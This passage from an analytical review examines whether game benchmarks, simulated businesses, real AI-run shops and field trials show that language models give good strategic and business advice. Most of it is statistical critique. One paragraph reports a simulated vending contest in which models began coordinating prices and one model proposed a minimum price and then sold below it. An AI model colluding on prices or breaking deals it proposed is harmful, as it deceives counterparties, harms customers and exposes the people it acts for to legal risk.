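| **Octothinker-8B-Base** | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| **Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct** | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| **DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B** | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play raised the three base models' scores by 8 to 10.5 points, but the two models that already had further training gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points. One explanation is that the games taught the base models skills that ordinary tuning also teaches, such as reasoning step by step and giving an answer in the required format.

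The format can't explain everything, because self-play also did better than imitation and training against a fixed opponent, which had the same format. Liu and colleagues argue that habits of reasoning carried over from the games to mathematics. Using a language model as a judge, they found that the trained model worked through cases one by one in 72% of its games and 71% of its mathematics solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions.

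Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, used the same three games and the smaller Qwen model, but had GPT-4 rate the reasoning as well. Their training replaces A with

A × φ + 0.2 × ψ

where φ measures from 0 to 1 how abstract the reasoning is, and ψ measures from −1 to 1 whether it develops over the game. Suppose that a win has an A of 0.7. With fully abstract reasoning that develops well, it counts as 0.9. With reasoning specific to the game (φ = 0) that doesn't develop (ψ = 0), it counts as nothing, and so does a loss. The reward therefore combines a payoff with a rater's judgement, and it can ignore who won.

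On the eight tests that the two studies share, this method raised the average from 33.1 to 43.3. When Feng and colleagues ran SPIRAL's own code, the average rose only to 37.5, a gain of 4.4 points compared with 10.5 in the original study. Some of the tests are also very small. The rise from 10% to 20% on one mathematics competition amounts to three more correct answers out of 30.

### Gains in mathematics and gains in strategy

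Almost all of these gains are in tasks without another player. They suggest that games can improve a model's reasoning, but a better mathematics score doesn't show that a model has become a better negotiator. Results in games outside the training set are more relevant. Liu and colleagues report win rates against Gemini 2.0 Flash for the base model, for an ordinary instruction-tuned model and for the model trained on all three games:

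| Win rate | Base | Instruction-tuned | Trained on games |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tic-tac-toe (in training)** | 17.5% | 52.7% | 54.3% |
| **Kuhn poker (in training)** | 21.5% | 48.5% | 53.9% |
| **Simple negotiation (in training)** | 15.6% | 46.2% | 33.2% |
| **Snake (new)** | 7.8% | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| **Pig Dice (new)** | 0.2% | 97.6% | 99.8% |
| **Truth and Deception (new)** | 49.6% | 75.5% | 84.0% |

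The game-trained model did far better than the base model, but the base model was probably failing to give usable moves. It lost more often than a random player at tic-tac-toe and poker, and it almost never won at Pig Dice, which involves a lot of luck. The game-trained model won about 6 percentage points more often than the instruction-tuned model on average in the three new games. It was clearly worse than the instruction-tuned model at the negotiation, even though it had trained on it.

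The choice of opponent could also change these conclusions. A model trained only on the negotiation won 98.6% of its Pig Dice games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, but only 1.1% against models trained on tic-tac-toe or poker. A tester who used only Gemini would have concluded that training on the negotiation also teaches a model to play Pig Dice.

Feng and colleagues report higher win rates than SPIRAL in the same three new games, including 35% in Snake compared with SPIRAL's 15%. They say each model played ten matches per game, but ten matches can't produce some of the rates they report, such as 96%. If each model did play ten matches of Snake, the difference there is only about one standard error.

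Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested transfer between games more directly in *GIFT*. They trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics, matrix games, tic-tac-toe or Who's the Spy, a version of the secret-word game. They tested each copy on all three games.

| Success rate | Matrix games | Tic-tac-toe | Who's the Spy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No further training** | 40% | 40% | 25% |
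| **Trained on mathematics** | 39% | 31% | 18% |
| **Trained on matrix games** | 64% | 23% | 27% |
| **Trained on tic-tac-toe** | 57% | 78% | 33% |
| **Trained on Who's the Spy** | 43% | 38% | 37% |

The model improved most at each game when it trained on that game. Training on tic-tac-toe also seems to have helped with matrix games, but training on matrix games made the model worse at tic-tac-toe. The scores for tic-tac-toe and Who's the Spy come from 100 rounds each, so differences of less than about 13 points could be due to chance. The results show no sign of a general strategic skill that improves no matter which game a model trains on.

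Lyu and colleagues emphasise a different result, from a model trained on mathematics and all three games. They tested it on two knowledge benchmarks, a sentence-writing task and questions about social situations, and report that the average rose from 42.00 with mathematics alone to 57.39 with the games added. But the four scores they list for mathematics alone average 52.51, so the gain is 4.9 points instead of 15.4. The model averaged 53.36 before any of this training, so it gained 4.0 points overall.

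Even this smaller gain depended on how the tasks were combined in training. When every update mixed all four tasks, the average was 52.99, slightly below the untrained model's. The 57.39 came from updating the model on one task at a time, in rotation. The same games could therefore appear useless or helpful depending on the training schedule, which has nothing to do with strategy.

### Chess lessons and far transfer in people

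Psychologists who study a similar question in people call it far transfer when practice at one skill improves a largely unrelated one, such as when chess lessons improve a child's mathematics. In a 2016 meta-analysis, *Do the Benefits of Chess Instruction Transfer to Academic and Cognitive Skills?*, Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet combined 24 studies of schoolchildren. Children who took chess lessons gained about a third of a standard deviation more than those who didn't, with a larger effect in mathematics than in reading.

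But almost none of the studies gave the comparison group another new activity, so the children may have benefited from extra attention or the excitement of doing something different. In *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017), Sala and Gobet also looked at music lessons and memory training, and found that better-designed studies showed smaller effects. They concluded that the evidence gave serious reason to doubt that such training improves general ability.

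Comparing a base model before and after game training doesn't show whether the games or training in general caused any improvement. Comparing chess pupils with children who got no lessons has the same weakness. SPIRAL has better controls because its comparison models were also trained, though also on games. A stronger test would train one copy of a model through self-play on games and another with the same amount of reinforcement learning on puzzles without an opponent, using the same answer format. Both copies would then play unseen games against several kinds of opponent. If the game-trained copy won more, it would have learned something about other players that puzzles don't teach.

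People and language models learn very differently, so weak far transfer in children doesn't imply weak far transfer in models. But the chess research shows how a ranking can carry over to other tasks even when the benefits of training don't. Strong chess players are, on average, more intelligent than other people, so chess skill is some evidence of how well a person will do elsewhere. That can be true even if chess lessons don't make anyone more intelligent, because people who already reason well may be more likely to become strong players.

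The same could be true of the ranking from GENSTRAT, which would make it vulnerable to training. New games prevent a model from memorising solutions, but a developer with access to the generator could train a model on thousands of games from the same family. The model's score would rise, but might no longer predict how well the model negotiates. A tester who suspects this should compare the model's rank in the generated games with its rank in games from a different source, ideally games the developer hasn't seen.

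## Testing whether real decisions improve

A model can keep its rank across dozens of unfamiliar games and still give poor advice on a real decision. A game's designer fixes the aims, the possible moves and when to count the score, but people making real decisions have to settle these things themselves. How they settle any one of them could overturn a result from the games.

| What a real decision adds | A game result it could overturn |
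|---|---|
| **Someone has to choose the goal** | GPT-5.2's wins in Payne's crisis games, where deaths didn't affect the score |
| **The best action may be on nobody's list** | The GENSTRAT ranking, because the models chose from a list of legal actions |
| **Some of the players are unknown** | A model's rank in GLEE, which changed with the model it faced |
| **Results come late and have many causes** | The benefit of Cicero's suggested moves, which Gu and colleagues measured one turn at a time |
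| **Nobody can play it again** | The case for advice B over advice A, which rests on an average over many negotiations |

These are only reasons for doubt. Evidence from real conflicts, shops and businesses can show how much they matter.

### Role-play as a forecast of real conflicts

Researchers were asking whether simulated interaction is informative long before language models could take part in it. Kesten Green's *Forecasting Decisions in Conflict Situations* (2002) compared three ways of predicting what the parties to a conflict would decide. Green wrote disguised descriptions of six real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute and a protest by artists who had occupied a museum. Forecasters chose from a short list of possible decisions.

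Some people read the description and made a forecast using their own judgement. Game theorists read the same material and could apply any theory they liked. Others played the parts of those involved and negotiated with each other, and the decision they reached counted as the forecast.

| | People | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| **Unaided judgement** | 290 | 28% |
| **Game theorists** | 21 | 37% |
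| **Role-play** | 933, who made 158 forecasts | 64% |

Guessing would have been right a little over a quarter of the time, so unaided judgement added almost nothing.

Later work suggests that the benefit comes from the interaction. In *Role Thinking* (2011), Green and J. Scott Armstrong, an early advocate of role-play as a forecasting method, asked people to think through each party's position before making a forecast. Naval postgraduate students were right 31% of the time and university students 33%, compared with 28% for guessing. Groups that acted out the same nine conflicts were right 60% of the time. Role players see how the other side reacts to their offers, which a person thinking alone has to guess.

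The 64% is limited evidence because it comes from only six conflicts. Even if one method had beaten another in all six, a sign test would give a p-value of about 0.03 (2 × 0.5⁶). Green also chose the conflicts and wrote the descriptions, and a different selection might have favoured a different method. Each role-play forecast took about six people, while a game theorist had to infer the payoffs from a short description, so the study isn't a full test of game theory.

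An accurate role-play would also repeat any mistake the nurses' union made. Green's results therefore support using role-play to learn what the other side may do, but they don't show which negotiator would get the better deal.

The role players were also people, and copies of a language model might not do as well. Researchers could test this by adapting Green's design. They could take conflicts that ended after the model's training cutoff, ask one copy to forecast each outcome, have several copies act out the parties, and compare how often each method was correct.

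### Simulated businesses

A simulated business is closer to everyday decisions than a wargame is, and it is scored in money. *AutoVend* (2026) lists several benchmarks of this kind, covering a vending machine, a supermarket, and up to four online stores that share a warehouse.

The best-known test of this kind is *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), in which a model orders stock, sets prices and tries to keep one simulated vending machine profitable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet managed the machine well in its best run. In its shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, the model acted as if its orders had arrived when they hadn't, failed to stock the machine, and decided to close the business. A good average across runs would not protect a real owner from such a failure, because the owner gets only one run.

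Comparisons with people are weak, and the two versions of the benchmark give opposite results. According to IntuitionLabs, leading models earned thousands of dollars in the first version, compared with $844 for the human baseline, but that baseline came from one person. For the second version, Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* gives an estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in a year, several times what the top models made. Andon Labs, the company that runs the benchmark, calculated that figure as roughly $206 a day for 302 days, and nobody actually earned it.

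*AI Can (Mostly) Outperform Human CEOs* (2024), by Hamza Mudassir and colleagues, compared GPT-4o with 344 people, including students and senior bank executives, at running a company in a simulation of the American car industry. GPT-4o did better than the best players on most measures, but it handled market shocks badly and the simulated board dismissed it sooner. A strategy that suits normal conditions can rank first until conditions change, so the ranking depends on how many shocks the designer includes.

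A simulation can also reward conduct that would get a real firm into trouble. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a contest between three models that could email each other. The models began to coordinate prices, but GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Real shopkeepers who fix prices can face prosecution, but a simulated balance reflects that risk only if the designer includes it in the simulation.

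### Real shops run by models

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs followed the first Vending-Bench with a real shop. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, while people did the physical work. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop lost money. The model was good at finding suppliers, but it passed up an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost $15 online, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid.

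Customers also talked it into discounts. It announced a plan to end them but was offering them again within days. In Vending-Bench 2, sales depend on price, season, weather and the day, according to the summary *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*. Because customers can't bargain with the model under such a formula, a good score gives little information about how it will handle customers who do, as those in the office did.

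Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) describes a later phase in which the shop used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, and weeks with losses largely disappeared. But Anthropic had also changed the instructions and tools, and staff had grown tired of pressing for discounts, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the models. One of the most useful changes was a procedure requiring the model to check prices and delivery times before answering a request.

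The newer models still made mistakes that would not have shown up in profit figures. A staff member proposed a contract to buy onions at a price set months in advance. The shop's model and a second model acting as its chief executive both welcomed the idea, until someone told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

Andon Labs then opened a shop on a San Francisco street. SFist's *New boutique in SF's Cow Hollow is completely run by AI* (2026) identifies the model behind its manager, an agent called Luna, as Claude Sonnet 4.6. The same model has played Vending-Bench 2, which allows a rough comparison:

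| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Vending-Bench 2 | Andon Market |
|---|---|---|
| **Starting money** | $500 | $100,000 |
| **Fixed costs** | $2 a day | $7,500 a month in rent, plus staff |
| **Customers** | A formula | People |
| **Runs** | Five | One |
| **Result** | More than $7,000 after a simulated year | About $13,000 lost in the first weeks |

The figures for the shop's rent and losses come from Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*. A balance of $7,000 wouldn't pay one month's rent, and by Luna's own accounting the shop needs to make about $500 a day to break even. The losses don't prove that success in the simulation fails to transfer, because a good human manager might have lost as much in the first weeks. Testing this would have required similar shops with human managers, but Andon Labs opened only one.

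Luna's individual mistakes are more informative than the loss. It scheduled no staff for opening day. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that four months later Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after being reminded of the attendance rules it had written. Another Andon Labs agent, at a café in Stockholm, ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, according to the company's account, quoted by Willison (2026). A simulated café would test for that mistake only if its designer had thought to leave out the stove.

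Axel Backlund, one of the founders, said that Luna can do each task separately but may lack "something more strategic", according to the trade blog post *When an AI agent opens a new store*. That is possible, but the failures reported so far are mostly lapses of memory and attention. Few involved predicting what a competitor or supplier would do.

### Models that trade for people

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) comes closer to testing strategy, because models bargained on both sides over things that people owned. Sixty-nine Anthropic employees each received $100 to spend and told Claude what they wanted to sell and buy. Agents then posted offers and haggled on the employees' behalf without checking back with them. The agents ran four markets at once. Employees exchanged the goods from only one of these, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

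Every agent in that market used Claude Opus 4.5. In two of the other markets, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The comparison between the models therefore depends on deals that nobody carried out, although participants didn't know at the time which market was real.

| | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| **Number of deals per person** | +2.07 | 0.001 |
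| **Price of the same item, when selling** | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| **Price of the same item, when buying** | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| **Satisfaction with each deal (1 to 7)** | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The average price was about $20, so the stronger model gained its owner more than a tenth of that. People's ratings of fairness were the same for both models. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance.

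Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. The data are consistent with this but don't establish it. The p-value for satisfaction implies a 95% interval from about −0.3 to +0.7 points, so users of Opus may have been noticeably more satisfied. The ratings did fail to separate the models in a sample where the payoffs separated them clearly, which is a practical reason to measure payoffs. (The prices aren't the whole result for the participants, either. One person's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already had.)

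Because a better price for one side is a worse price for the other, the price advantages would tend to cancel out if everyone switched from Haiku to Opus. Any overall benefit would have to come from better matches or additional deals.

Anthropic also reports that the choice of model mattered much more than telling an agent to bargain aggressively, which had no significant effect. But the estimate for aggressive buyers is imprecise: +$0.56 with a p-value of 0.778, which implies a 95% confidence interval from about −$3.30 to +$4.40. An aggressive instruction could have saved buyers more than Opus did without the study detecting it. The result therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with the negotiation contest run by Vaccaro and colleagues, where prompts made a large difference.

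### Advice to businesses in Kenya

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 640 owners of small businesses in Kenya, such as food stalls, poultry farms and internet cafés. The trial ran from May to November 2023. Unlike Luna and the Project Deal agents, the model only advised the owners, who made the decisions themselves.

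Otis and colleagues randomly chose 322 of the owners to get an assistant through WhatsApp. It was based on GPT-4, a model now several generations old, and answered each question with three to five suggestions suited to small Kenyan firms. The other 318 owners got a standard business guide, so both groups received some help. Every owner reported revenue and profit in three surveys before the trial, and most completed four more after it began. The researchers combined these figures into one index and registered their main analysis in advance.

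| | Effect of access to the assistant, in standard deviations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| **All firms** | +0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 |
| **Firms below the median before the trial** | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| **Firms above the median before the trial** | +0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 |

The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports a loss of nearly 10% for weaker firms and a possible gain of over 15% for stronger ones. The evidence is better for the loss than for the gain. After correction for the number of tests, the p-values in Otis and colleagues' appendix are 0.02 for the loss, 0.09 for the gain and 0.02 for the difference between the two groups.

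The interval around the average of 0.05 runs from a fall of about 7% to a rise of about 17%, relative to the control group's monthly profits, so the advice may still have had an effect overall. The trial can't rule out a 10% rise in profits, and many businesses would gladly pay for an adviser that achieved one.

The control group may also have had similar help. In the appendix, 38% of the group said they used ChatGPT at least once a week before the trial. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers' article for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, instead reports that 80% of participants had never used ChatGPT or a similar tool. If the appendix is right, the trial partly compared one model's advice with another's.

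### Why weaker firms did worse

Weaker and stronger owners asked about similar subjects and received similar advice. When Otis and colleagues trained a program to predict an owner's group from their questions, it was right 49% of the time, no better than always guessing the larger group. Owners received about 24 suggestions each on average, and the two groups chose to follow different ones. Among weaker firms, access to the assistant raised the share that reported discounts or advertising by 12 percentage points, from 39%. Stronger owners more often reported changes specific to their business, such as renting out gaming accessories in an internet café.

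A discount can easily reduce profits. If a shop buys an item for 70 shillings and sells it for 100, cutting the price by 10% lowers its margin from 30 shillings to 20, so it must sell 50% more to earn the same profit. Whether sales rise that much depends partly on whether the shop next door cuts its price too. Discounting is therefore one of the few topics in the trial that involve strategic competence. Much of the advice concerned topics like chicken health or stock records, which involve no opponent.

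This account of the losses is plausible but tentative. Otis and colleagues developed it after seeing the results, and they didn't randomise which suggestions owners followed. In an early draft, they offered a different explanation, that weaker owners asked for help with harder problems.

The trial shows why rating the advice would have been a poor way to judge its value. The same suggestions probably helped some owners and harmed others, so no single rating could be right for both groups.

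Other field trials have found the opposite pattern. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), an AI assistant made weaker customer-service staff at the online retailer Alibaba faster and better, while the best staff's service quality declined. The best staff used the suggestions less than others did, and the study attributes their decline to disrupted attention as they handled several chats at once. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) also notes that AI often narrows differences within fairly similar groups of workers. One likely reason for the contrast with Kenya is that a customer-service worker needs a good answer to a question already asked, while a business owner has to decide which problem to work on and which of two dozen ideas to try. Strategic advice is more like the owner's case, but only one of these trials tested that kind of decision.

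### How many firms a field test needs

Profits vary so much between firms that the effect of good advice is hard to see. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect in a two-sided test at the 5% level, each arm of a trial needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)²

firms, where σ is the standard deviation of profits and δ is the difference to detect. If σ equals average profit and the advice raises profits by 10%, σ/δ is 10 and n is about 1,570. In Kenya, monthly profits before the trial averaged 19,550 shillings with a standard deviation of 23,420. That ratio of 1.2 raises the requirement to about 2,250 firms in each arm, seven times as many as the trial had.

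Surveying each firm several times greatly reduces the number of firms needed. Suppose that any two surveys of the same firm have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging four surveys taken after the advice cuts the variance to 62.5% of that of a single survey, and adjusting for three surveys taken beforehand cuts it further, to 25%. The study then needs only a quarter as many firms, or about 390 in each arm instead of 1,570.

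Other features of a real trial raise the required number of firms again. In Kenya, 275 of the 322 owners with access (85%) used the assistant at all. If advice raises users' profits by 10% and does nothing for the rest, the average rise is 8.5%, and the trial needs about 37% more firms than if every owner used the assistant. If the sample is split evenly between strong and weak firms, detecting a 10-point difference between their responses takes about four times as many firms as detecting a 10% average effect.

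Comparing two models as advisers requires the largest sample. If one raises profits by 10% and the other by 8%, the gap is a fifth as large as before, so the trial needs 25 times as many firms. That is about 39,200 in each arm, or 9,800 with the repeated surveys.

Advised firms may also gain by taking customers from firms in the control group. Each such sale would then count twice, as a gain for the advised group and a loss for the control group, and the trial would overstate the benefit of giving every firm the adviser. Otis and colleagues checked for such spillovers and ruled them out as an explanation of their results. In a trial of pricing advice within one town, assigning whole markets at random would be safer, but this again requires more firms.

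Measuring a narrower outcome can make a trial feasible. The van-buying company in the earlier example could record the difference between each price its staff pay and the van's guide price. If these differences have a standard deviation of 8% of the guide price, the trial would need about 1,000 purchases in each arm to detect a saving of 1%, which a large fleet could provide.

### Comparing games and ratings as predictors

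A buyer who can't run such a trial has to choose an adviser using game scores or ratings. To find out which is the better guide, researchers would need to score the same models in three ways:

- In games, by each model's average payoff over many varied games and opponents, including some that need alliances or a lasting reputation.
- By raters, who read each model's advice on real cases without knowing which model wrote it or what happened afterwards.
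- In the field, by what people earn when researchers randomly assign them one of the models or no model.

The researchers would finalize the game scores and the ratings before the field results came in, then test how well each predicted those results, both alone and with the other held constant. If only the game scores predicted them, buyers could ignore the ratings. If both did, a weighted combination might work best. If neither did, benchmarks of either kind would be a poor basis for choosing an adviser.

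Noise in the field results would hide much of any real relationship. Suppose that models' true effects on profit have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and that each model advises 1,000 firms whose profits vary by 50% of the average after the repeated surveys. The error in each model's field score is then 50/√1,000, or about 1.6 points. The correlation that researchers observe is the true one multiplied by

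√(3² / (3² + 1.6²)) ≈ 0.88

so a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as about 0.7. With only 100 firms for each model, it would appear as about 0.4. Ten models with 1,000 firms each would already require 10,000 firms, and an observed correlation of 0.7 between ten pairs of scores has a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 0.9. Measuring prices paid would be much cheaper than measuring profits, and would leave money to test more models.

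None of the studies described so far combines all three scores. Shadarevian and colleagues compared game payoffs with people's votes, but their final outcome was another set of games. Gu and colleagues had both ratings and payoffs for advice, but only for one adviser and only in Diplomacy. The Kenyan trial measured real profits, but it used one model and didn't score it in any games. Project Deal had ratings and prices for two models, Opus and Haiku, but neither is in the GENSTRAT ranking. Adding them wouldn't be enough, because with only two models, any test that ranked Opus above Haiku would seem to be a perfect predictor.
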